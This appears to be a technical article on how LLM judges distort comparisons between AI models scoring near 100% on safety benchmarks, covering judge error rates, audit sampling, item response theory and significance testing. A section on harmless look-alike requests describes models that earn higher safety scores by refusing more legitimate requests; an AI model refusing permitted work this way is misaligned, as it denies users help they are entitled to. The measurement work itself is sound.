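On biology questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent error would be flagging a safe response as unsafe. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Adjusting both models' scores using Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25% of the older Gemma model's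 correct answers, but only 2.5% of Qwen's.

Fiedler recommends estimating d − f for each model and checking whether the two values differ. They clearly differed in biology. In mathematics, the check did not detect a difference, since the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were only 0.3 points apart. Passing the check is therefore necessary but far from sufficient when two models are close.

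### One judge, two versions of a model

Developers most often compare a new model with the one it replaces, and they may assume that an unchanged judge will treat both alike. Li tested this assumption, again outside safety, using 250 software problems and 35 published versions of one coding agent, most with different underlying models. Three judges read each problem and the agent's proposed fix and decided whether the fix worked, and software tests supplied the reference labels. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions under each judge, for a total of 60 comparisons.

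Li detected differential error in 32 of the 60. In simulations where the judges' errors depended on the problem and on whether the fix worked, but not on the agent, differential error was detected about 1% of the time. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. After one change to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini's judgments and by 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol's.

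These distortions rarely reversed the conclusion. All three judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, and none turned a significant improvement into a significant decline. Accepting a failed fix corresponds to missing an unsafe response in a safety test, and such misses have little effect on scores near the ceiling.

Li's data on customer service are a closer parallel, because there the judge rejected good work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o handled requests from retail customers, and an attempt counted as a success if the shop's database ended up in the right state. Claude succeeded 9 points more often, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The shop's policy forbade agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful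 conversations but in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

GPT-6 Sol may well have applied the policy correctly, since the reference labels didn't reflect the rule. But a safety rubric's ban on "specific quantities" could similarly produce many false alarms for a model that often names doses and hardly any for one that doesn't.

Regularly retesting the judge on a fixed set of old, labelled answers won't catch this, because the judge can give the same verdicts on those answers every time and still misjudge a new model's answers.

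### Calibrating the judge on each model

The obvious remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, but the false-alarm rate then no longer cancels out of the gap between models, and each model's estimate adds its own uncertainty. With 200 safe and 50 unsafe labelled answers from each model, the margin on the gap between A and B is 2.9 points for 1,000 prompts, compared with 1.5 points for one shared set of 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers. Separate estimates require twice as many labels, and even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a margin of about 2.5 points.

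Collecting 50 unsafe answers from A would also take about 10,000 prompts. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting each model separately avoided the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Reusing the labels from a model's previous version saves labeling but can be worse than making no correction. In Li's coding data, it raised the average error in a gap from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' typical d − f was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied every remaining error by about three to five. Chance errors were multiplied too, but in simulations without differential error the same procedure raised the average error by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

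### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids error rates altogether. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the model's own answers, and the evaluators measure how far the judge's count is off in that sample. Counting an unsafe verdict as 1 and a safe one as 0,

estimated unsafe rate = flagged rate over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labelled answers.

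Suppose the judge flags 1.4% of model A's answers. In a random sample of 200 of A's answers, the judge flags 3 and people find 1 unsafe, so the judge's rate is too high by 2 in 200, or one percentage point. Subtracting this from 1.4% gives an estimate of 0.4%. The correction only measures the judge's errors on A, so model B needs its own human-labeled sample.

Near the ceiling, this simple version is worse than ignoring the judge. Most of the judge's flags on A are wrong, so the difference between its verdicts and the human labels varies more than the labels alone, and the variance of the estimate more than doubles. A tuned version, often called PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight for A is about 0.29, almost exactly the share of the judge's flags on A that are correct.

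Even the tuned version gains little when two models are close. Li compared intervals for the gap between two versions of a coding agent, using test results on 80 problems in place of human labels. The test results alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide. The simple version widened it to 19.8, and the tuned version narrowed it by 5%, to 14.2. Successive versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so there is less difference between them for the judge's verdicts to predict.

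Dorner and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula can do much better. The best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Using the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

1/(1 − ρ²).

If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels, however many answers it grades. Dorner and colleagues were considering new models that outperform their judges, but the condition also holds almost always near the ceiling. A is safe 99.5% of the time, so a judge would have to be right on more than 99.5% of its answers to avoid this limit.

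The judge in the running example is right on 98.9% of A's answers, but using it falls well short of doubling the effective number of labels. Its ρ² is 0.23 for A and 0.43 for B, so it could save at most 23% of the labels for A and 43% for B.

The proof assumes that evaluators choose which answers to label without looking at the judge's verdicts. The judge can be more useful if evaluators use its verdicts to choose which answers people label.

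### Label every flag and a sample of the rest

In a random audit, every answer has a known chance of getting a human label, and that chance can depend on the judge's verdict. An unsafe answer with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten if it is selected and zero if it isn't, so it contributes one on average. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever the judge's error rates are. Ameur and colleagues use a refined version that also predicts the label of each unaudited answer, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

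They tested it on four partly simulated agents, not on safety data. When every agent's score got the same correction, the largest bias in any agent's success rate was 24.5 points and the ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts, even when the correction used the judge's exact average error rates. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points when averaged over many repetitions, but the score from a single audit was typically off by about two points, twice the gap between A and B.

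To reduce that error, labels should go where the verdict leaves the most doubt. Ameur and colleagues derive that the chance of auditing an answer should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the chance that an answer with that verdict is unsafe. They also set a minimum audit chance for every answer. About 29% of A's flagged answers are unsafe, but only about 0.1% of its unflagged ones, so the rule makes a flagged answer 14 times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one. Once there are about 85 labels for A, or 130 for B, every flagged answer is audited.

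In practice, people label every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. There are only about 36 flags for A and B, and labelling them removes every false alarm from the comparison, leaving 4 confirmed unsafe answers for A and 12 for B. Evaluators therefore don't need to know whether the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for both models.

They still need the random sample of unflagged answers, because it is the only part of the audit that can show how many unsafe answers the judge missed. If the judge caught 80% of A's unsafe answers but only 20% of B's, people might confirm 4 for A and 3 for B, and the ranking would be wrong again.

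The table compares three ways to use 236 labels on A and B. The margins are for the true gap on these 1,000 prompts and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. They are also rough, because there are so few unsafe answers.

| How people use 236 labels | 95% margin on the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 118 random answers from each model, ignoring the judge | 2.4 |
| The same random answers, with tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |
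| All 36 flags, plus 100 random unflagged answers from each model | 1.2 |

Reading 300 unflagged answers from each model would cut the last margin to 0.6 points and bring the total to about 640 labels. That is a lot of work for a one-point gap, but it is less than a third of the 2,000 answers in the test.

Checking only whether the ranking is right may need fewer labels. With 4 confirmed unsafe answers for A and 12 for B, the ranking is wrong or tied only if the judge missed at least eight more unsafe answers from A than from B. If people read a random sample of 310 of A's unflagged answers and found nothing unsafe, that would be implausible, because if the judge had missed eight or more of A's unsafe answers, the sample would contain at least one of them more than 95% of the time.

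Auditors who check the result after every label and stop as soon as it looks decisive need wider intervals. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after each of 3,000 answers contained the true value at every step in only 54% of runs. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in more than 99%. The researchers also recommend publishing the range of ranks each model could hold instead of a single rank.

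All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. If people read 100 of A's 986 unflagged answers and wrongly mark one as unsafe, that mistake counts as about ten unsafe answers, which adds a percentage point to A's unsafe rate and cancels its lead over B. A mistake on a flagged answer changes the count by only one. Evaluators should have a second person check every unsafe label in the random sample, ideally without knowing which model wrote the answer or what the first person decided. They should also include some answers that the first person marked safe, so that the second person can't assume every answer they see was marked unsafe.

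## Modelling the difficulty of the test prompts

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to learn more from the verdicts they already have. An ordinary safety score counts every item equally, whether all models pass it or only a few do. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates how hard each item is and uses those estimates to place the tested models on a common scale. Models that all score close to 100% can end up far apart on that scale, which suggests the method might be able to rank them.

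### The two-parameter model

The version that safety researchers mostly use describes each model with one number and each item with two. A model's ability, θ, represents how safe it is. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The chance P that a model passes is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

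which is the same as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

The left side of the second formula is the log-odds of passing, measured in logits. With a discrimination of 1, a model 1 logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a model 4.6 logits above passes it 99% of the time.

How much a verdict reveals about a model's ability depends on how uncertain the verdict was beforehand. Statisticians measure this as information:

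I = a² × P × (1 − P).

The standard error of the model's estimated ability is one over the square root of the total information from all the items. The table uses items with a discrimination of 1.

| Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items passed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

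An item that a model passes 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as one it passes half the time. Higher discrimination gives an item more information near its difficulty, but when models score near the ceiling, most items are far below their level.

### Spreading out the scores above 95%

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers conclude that the fit still distinguishes models whose raw scores have saturated. In their example, models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart in ability.

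On 1,000 prompts, those two scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure. If every prompt had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model's fitted ability would be the log-odds of its score.

| Failures in 1,000 | Score | Fitted ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 95.7% | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.60 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 5.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 6.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

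The formula alone spreads these models over 3.8 logits. The first and last do differ in how often the judge flags them, but that was already clear from their failure counts of 43 and 1. The differences among the best models are much less certain. One more flag, which could easily be a false alarm, would lower the top model's ability by 0.69 logits, nearly 30 times as much as it would lower the ability of the model with 43 failures.

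The fitted scale also adds no evidence about the running example. A has 14 flags and B has 22, a gap of 0.8 points on the ordinary scale and 0.46 logits on the fitted one. The gap is about 1.3 times its standard error on both scales.

Spagliardi and colleagues' estimates are steadier than those in the table because they include a prior, an assumption about where abilities lie before any verdicts come in. Their prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, pulls extreme estimates towards zero. In the equal-item example, it would reduce the effect of the extra flag from 0.69 to 0.13 logits and the top model's standard error from 1.0 to 0.38. But the fitted ability would then correspond to about six failures in 1,000, when the judge found one. The prior also fits this benchmark badly. Under it, about 12% of models would have abilities above 1.19, but at least 87%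 do. The "five units" are therefore standard deviations of the prior, not of the models' actual abilities.

Changing the scale cannot separate models that gave identical answers. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, simulated test-takers whose average ability rose from 0 to 3 while the test stayed the same. The share with perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. Among the top fifth, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to 43, and the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.55 to 0.28. Choi's alternative model, which puts an upper limit on ability, did no better. Choi concludes that the data lose information at the ceiling and that a different scale cannot restore it.

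Spagliardi and colleagues compared their fitted rankings with the raw scores and found rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the fit preserves the overall order, but it hardly tests the order at the top. Reversing the order of only the ten best models out of 77 would still give a rank correlation of 0.996. A better test would be to fit the statistical model on half of the prompts and check whether the safest models come out in the same order on the other half.

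### What the fitted scale adds

The fitted scale ranks models as their raw scores do if every item has the same discrimination. Otherwise, the ranking also depends on which items each model fails. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two models with equal accuracy can then get different abilities. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on a score that weights each item by its discrimination, regardless of its difficulty. Two models with ten failures each could therefore get quite different abilities if one failed items with a discrimination of 2 and the other failed items with a discrimination of 0.5.

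This extra detail is useful if the most discriminating items also best reflect safety. But discrimination measures only how closely an item follows the general pattern of passes and failures. Helping someone make a nerve agent can therefore lower a model's score less than telling a rude joke, if the joke item follows that pattern more closely.

The statistical model also assumes that the tested models rank in the same order on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of passing each one. If model A is safer on medical questions and model B is safer on weapons questions, giving each a single ability score hides that difference.

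The fitted scale is most useful when test-takers get different items. In another of Choi's simulations, each person took only 12 easy items from a set of 25. Predictions of performance on the whole set were typically off by 0.24 using the raw score and by 0.10 using the fitted model. When a group near the ceiling took all 25 items, the raw score was more accurate (an error of 0.054, against 0.094 for the fitted model) because the prior pulled the model's estimates towards an average well below the group's level. Most safety leaderboards resemble the second case, since many models score high and all of them get the same prompts.

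### Eight benchmarks, three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter model more widely. The team collected answers from 192 AI models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. They then looked for factors, underlying traits that could explain why AI models that do well on one benchmark do well or badly on another. This step used the 134 AI models with a valid verdict on every item.

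One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%. The statistical criteria differ on whether to use two or three factors, and the researchers are confident only that there are at least two. A single overall safety score is therefore a poor summary of these benchmarks.

The table shows the three factors, with the researchers' names for them, and how each benchmark's answers were graded.

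| Factor | Benchmarks | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the factors by what the benchmarks ask, but caution that the names are not validated. The right-hand column suggests another interpretation, that the factors reflect how answers are graded. All four benchmarks with LLM judges share a factor, and so do the two that rely on string matching, in which a program searches each answer for set phrases. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, so its grouping with a health benchmark is odd. A shared weakness of string matching could explain the grouping, but so could content or chance. Re-grading all eight benchmarks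 with one judge and repeating the analysis would help to show which explanation is right.

### When the safer model just refuses more

Unlike the other benchmarks in its group, OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Models' abilities on it correlated negatively with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refused harmful requests more often therefore also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

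This matters for any gap between two models, even one that careful human labels have confirmed. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request seems dangerous enough, and A and B are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. B refuses 98.5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless look-alikes. Assume also that the apparent danger of both kinds of request is normally distributed with the same spread. Lowering B's threshold until it refuses 99.5% of harmful requests, as A does, would then raise its refusals of harmless look-alikes to about 11%. B would match A's safety score without getting any better at recognising danger.

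This explanation is easier to check than the gap itself. In this example, a one-point difference on harmful requests comes with a six-point difference on harmless ones, and a test with 500 harmless look-alikes would detect the larger difference about nine times in ten. Graders also tend to agree well about whether an answer is a refusal.

The correlations do not show that refusal explains most gaps near the ceiling. They come from models of very different sizes and ages. Their squares show that results on the harmless requests account for only 45% to 59% of the variance in the other two benchmarks. A new model can also improve on both kinds of request, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

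Averaging the two kinds of test hides the trade-off, because a strict model and a permissive one can get the same average for opposite reasons. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging made the combined score easier to estimate from a few items. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full result rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The reversed average is a coherent measure of strictness, but it rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so it should not be used as a measure of quality. Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests avoid this problem.

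### Short adaptive tests

Both groups also used item response theory to shorten tests. In computerized adaptive testing, a program starts by guessing that a model's ability is middling and picks the item that is most informative at that level. After the grader scores the response, the program updates its guess and picks the next item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced the version that Spagliardi and colleagues extended to safety.

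Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly held back ten models, fitted the items on the rest, and tested how well a few items reproduced the held-back models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with random items |
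|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar results. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimates of a model's full score from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

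These savings help a developer who wants to check every version of a model during training, but they don't help much with comparing models near the ceiling. Among ten models, the rank correlation can be 0.95 even if the three safest are in reverse order.

Adaptive selection can also concentrate grader errors. Suppose about half of all models answer the painkiller question with a dose, and the judge wrongly flags every one that does. The item looks ideal because models pass it about half the time. It is only a thousandth of the full test, but an adaptive program could pick it for many models, and it would supply a tenth of the verdicts in a ten-item test.

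The item estimates are unreliable when few models have taken the test. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the items on half of the models, picked the 25 most discriminating, and refitted them on the other half. On HarmBench, those items kept only 38% of their discrimination, compared with 76% when the fit used priors that discourage extreme values.

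With even fewer models, the scale can become meaningless. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a two-parameter fit to 15 models that did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities are far from normally distributed. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), the study found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item properties well. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for SafetyBench and WMDP and 77 for Anthropic Red Team, but most of those 77 scored near the top.

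### Where the grader's errors go

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one judge per benchmark, the one its makers prescribed. With a single judge, the fit attributes every verdict entirely to the model and the item. If the judge wrongly flags many models on one item, the item's estimated difficulty rises. If it grades one model's style too harshly, that model's estimated ability falls. Random mistakes make an item look less discriminating. The fit can look excellent despite any of these errors.

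In the running example, the flagged-rate formula implies that the judge passes an answer with probability 0.20 + 0.79P, where P is the probability that the answer is safe. The pass probability therefore ranges from 20% to 99%. On 1,000 equal items, even a perfectly safe model would have a fitted ability of only about 4.6. The true gap between A and B shrinks from 1.11 logits to 0.46.

Educational testing already has a model of this shape, the four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord published in 1981. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) describes it. For each item, the probability of a correct answer has a lower limit above 0, to allow for lucky guesses, and an upper limit below 1, to allow for careless slips by able people. With an LLM judge, the lower limit can represent misses and the upper limit false alarms.

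Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both limits on their safety data. Adding a lower limit improved the fit on HarmBench by one of two criteria, and they suspect that the judge was lenient on some items. Adding an upper limit never improved the fit, but this is weak evidence that false alarms were rare. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter model fit the data worse than the simpler model it contains, which can only happen if the fitting procedure fails. Each benchmark also had only about 170 models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce fewer than two false alarms on a typical item.

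A single upper limit for the whole benchmark would be easier to estimate but still wouldn't identify the false alarms. If the judge marks 1% of each top model's responses as failures, the verdicts alone can't show whether those failures are real or the judge's mistakes.

The upper limit has worked better for finding wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, some of which include safety questions. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that very able models always match the answer key and once assuming that such models never do. If the second version fits better, the key is suspect. GPT-5.4, after weighing assessments from several strong models, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspect items.

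Evaluators could look for the same pattern in safety verdicts. If the judge flags the safest models on an item more often than the weaker ones, a person should read those answers. This might happen when the best models give an exact dose and the weaker ones refuse. However, the method needs models to disagree. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions.

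Odd results for one model can be informative too. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its overall ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for models that had changed their behaviour during a test. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs in which a model became extremely cautious in one harm category, but only 35% of those in which it became so in every category. A judge that is harsh on A in a single category might produce a similarly surprising pattern, while one that is harsh on all of A's answers would mostly make A look less safe.

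### Adding the judge to the model

The many-facet Rasch model gives the judge a number of its own. For yes/no verdicts, the formula is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b − s,

where s is the judge's severity. A severe judge has a higher s, which lowers every model's chance of passing. For graded scales, the formula gives the log-odds of one grade over the grade below and subtracts a further term for that step. Severity can only be estimated if at least two judges grade overlapping sets of answers. With one judge, raising s by 1 and lowering every b by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged.

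*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) does not fit this model, but its Bengali safety benchmark provides an example of judges differing in severity. Two judges graded the same 15,822 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 53.6% unsafe and Gemini-3.1-Pro marked 50.0%, a difference of about 0.14 logits, but they ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98). If the difference in logits stayed the same near the ceiling, a flagged rate of 1.0% under Gemini would be about 1.15% under Claude.

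Differences in severity can be much larger. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied the many-facet model to 12 LLM judges of essays and found that their severities spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five judge version changes in the study shifted severity, by up to 133 points. Correcting for severity is therefore important when different judges, or different versions of one judge, have graded different models.

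If the same judges grade A and B, their severity cancels out of the gap between the two models. The basic formula has no term for a judge that is harsher on one model than the other. It also omits the item-by-judge interaction, the largest source of variation in Messing's safety data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that LLM judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in fields such as finance, so a single severity value is too simple even for one judge.

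Researchers can add terms for such interactions. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) does this for nine LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech. It uses a scale that thousands of human raters had already calibrated, so it can compare the LLMs with people as well as with each other. The nine LLMs' ratings varied with question order and with the group a comment targeted. Across a larger set of 33 LLMs, more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52).

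A comparison of A and B would benefit from a term for each judge's extra harshness towards each model. This term would show whether one judge treats A differently than the other judges do. If all the judges treated A unfairly, the estimate of A's ability would include their shared bias, so evaluators would still need human reference labels to detect it.

Safety researchers have made little use of such models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls combining judge effects with item response theory a gap in existing research.

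### What harder prompts can and cannot repair

Harder prompts address the shortage of information. Suppose evaluators find 100 prompts on which A gives unsafe answers 36.5% of the time and B does 63.5% of the time, which keeps the true gap at 1.11 logits. The judge in the running example would flag about 30 of A's answers and 51 of B's. The difference in flagged answers is about 3.2 times its standard error, compared with 1.3 times for the original 1,000 prompts.

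False alarms also matter less on the harder prompts. On the original test, a difference of 0.8 points between the judge's false-alarm rates on A and B could explain the whole published gap. On the harder prompts, a one-point difference would change the 21-point gap by only 0.4 points. Misses matter more because there are many more unsafe answers, but the judge's detection rate would have to be 34 points lower on B than on A to hide the gap.

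These figures assume that the judge is as accurate on hard prompts as on easy ones, which is unlikely. Prompts are often hard because the harm is subtle or the request is ambiguous, and graders disagree on those cases. Some items will look hard only because of the rubric. Spagliardi and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if the judge gave it the highest safety category, so part of a benchmark's difficulty in their data may come from answers that fell just short of that category. A person should check the answers to the hardest-looking items before anyone uses those items to rank models.

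A finer rubric can add information without new prompts. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that an item with five grades can carry up to four times the total information of a yes/no item with the same discrimination. However, the judge has to use the grades meaningfully. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, LLMs used the five-point scales for dehumanisation, violence and genocide so erratically that the steps between grades were out of order. The LLMs still agreed well with one another on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76).

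Harder prompts may also measure something different. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in a document or web page. A's lead on direct requests may therefore disappear or reverse on the harder test. Neither test measures the unsafe rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often users send such prompts. A model that refuses almost everything would do well on even a very hard set of harmful requests, so the harmless look-alikes need to become harder too.

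## Testing whether a gap between two models is real

Harder prompts would widen the gap between A and B, but developers mostly compare models on existing tests. On the 1,000 prompts in the running example, the judge flags B's answers 0.79 percentage points more often than A's on average. The standard error of that gap is 0.59 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.0. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if both models had the same flagged rate, is 0.18, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

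### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between the models on each prompt. Models tend to fail on the same prompts, and subtracting one model's verdict from the other's removes the variation that comes from prompts being hard for both.

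Suppose the judge's 14 flags on A and 22 flags on B are distributed like this.

| | B flagged | B passed |
|---|---|---|
| **A flagged** | 6 | 8 |
| **A passed** | 16 | 970 |

McNemar's test uses only the 24 prompts on which the verdicts differ. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, excludes the rest because they carry no information about which model is better. If A and B had the same flagged rate, each of the 24 prompts would be equally likely to count against either model. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would then occur 15% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.15. A normal approximation gives 0.10, which overstates the evidence.

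Pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.59 to 0.49 points, but the gap still isn't significant. For it to be significant, at least 18 of the 24 prompts where the verdicts differ would have to count against B. If the verdicts differed on only five prompts, even a 5–0 split would not be significant (p = 0.06). A model with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts is therefore not significantly better than one with five flags.

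Much of the noise in this example comes from the judge. If the judge made no errors on the same answers, it would find 5 unsafe answers from A and 15 from B. The p-value would then be between 0.002 and 0.04, depending on how many prompts both models failed.

### Intervals near 100%

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Evaluators take the observed failure rate and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails on small tests and at extreme scores. The standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so it shrinks as that rate approaches zero. If every answer is safe, the interval has no width, wrongly suggesting that the model is certain never to fail. With one to three failures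 on 1,000 prompts, the lower end of the interval is below zero.

Three other intervals avoid these problems:

- The Wilson interval considers each possible true rate, calculates the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors.
- The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary.
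- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and updates them with the data. After k failures in n answers, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k.

The table shows 95% intervals for the unsafe rate, in percent, for a perfect grader and 1,000 prompts.

| Failures | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.37 |
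| 1 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 1.17 | 0.16 to 1.16 | 0.22 to 1.16 |

When a model passes every prompt, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its unsafe rate. For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, because a model with that unsafe rate would pass all of them about one time in twenty. The table's limits are slightly higher because its intervals allow for error on both sides.

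Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items. At 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did no better than the normal approximation. It also fails on a perfect score, because every resample is perfect too.

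Miller, by contrast, recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. But near the ceiling, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. If the true unsafe rate is 0.5%, like A's, and the grader is perfect, the normal interval from 1,000 prompts contains the true rate only 87% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 96% of the time and is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use the normal one.

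Bowyer and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian comparison of two models, which gives the probability that one is better. If the 14 and 22 flags are treated as unpaired, there is a 91% probability that B's flagged rate is higher. This figure applies to the flagged rate and not to whether B is less safe, because the calculation treats every flag as correct.

### How many prompts a one-point gap needs

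Evaluators can work out before a test how large it must be. For a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ, the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the models' verdicts on one prompt. The 80% is called the test's power.

| Design for comparing A and B | Prompts needed |
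|---|---|
| Perfect judge, unpaired | 1,550 |
| The example's judge, unpaired | 4,400 |
| The example's judge, paired, with the overlap shown above | 3,000 |

The judge's errors nearly triple the number of prompts the unpaired test needs, because they shrink the measured gap and add false alarms. The increase is larger when models are safer. If both models halved their unsafe rates, to 0.25% and 0.75%, the true gap would halve but the false alarms would remain. The test would then need about 3,100 prompts with a perfect judge, twice as many as before, and about 13,800 with this judge, three times as many as before.

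Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, but he illustrates this with a gap of three points. With 1,000 prompts and the example's judge, an unpaired test would detect the gap between A and B only about 27% of the time. Whenever it did, it would also exaggerate the gap, because the observed difference has to be at least 1.2 points to be significant, about 50% more than the 0.79 points the judge produces on average. A significant result from a small test is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the difference.

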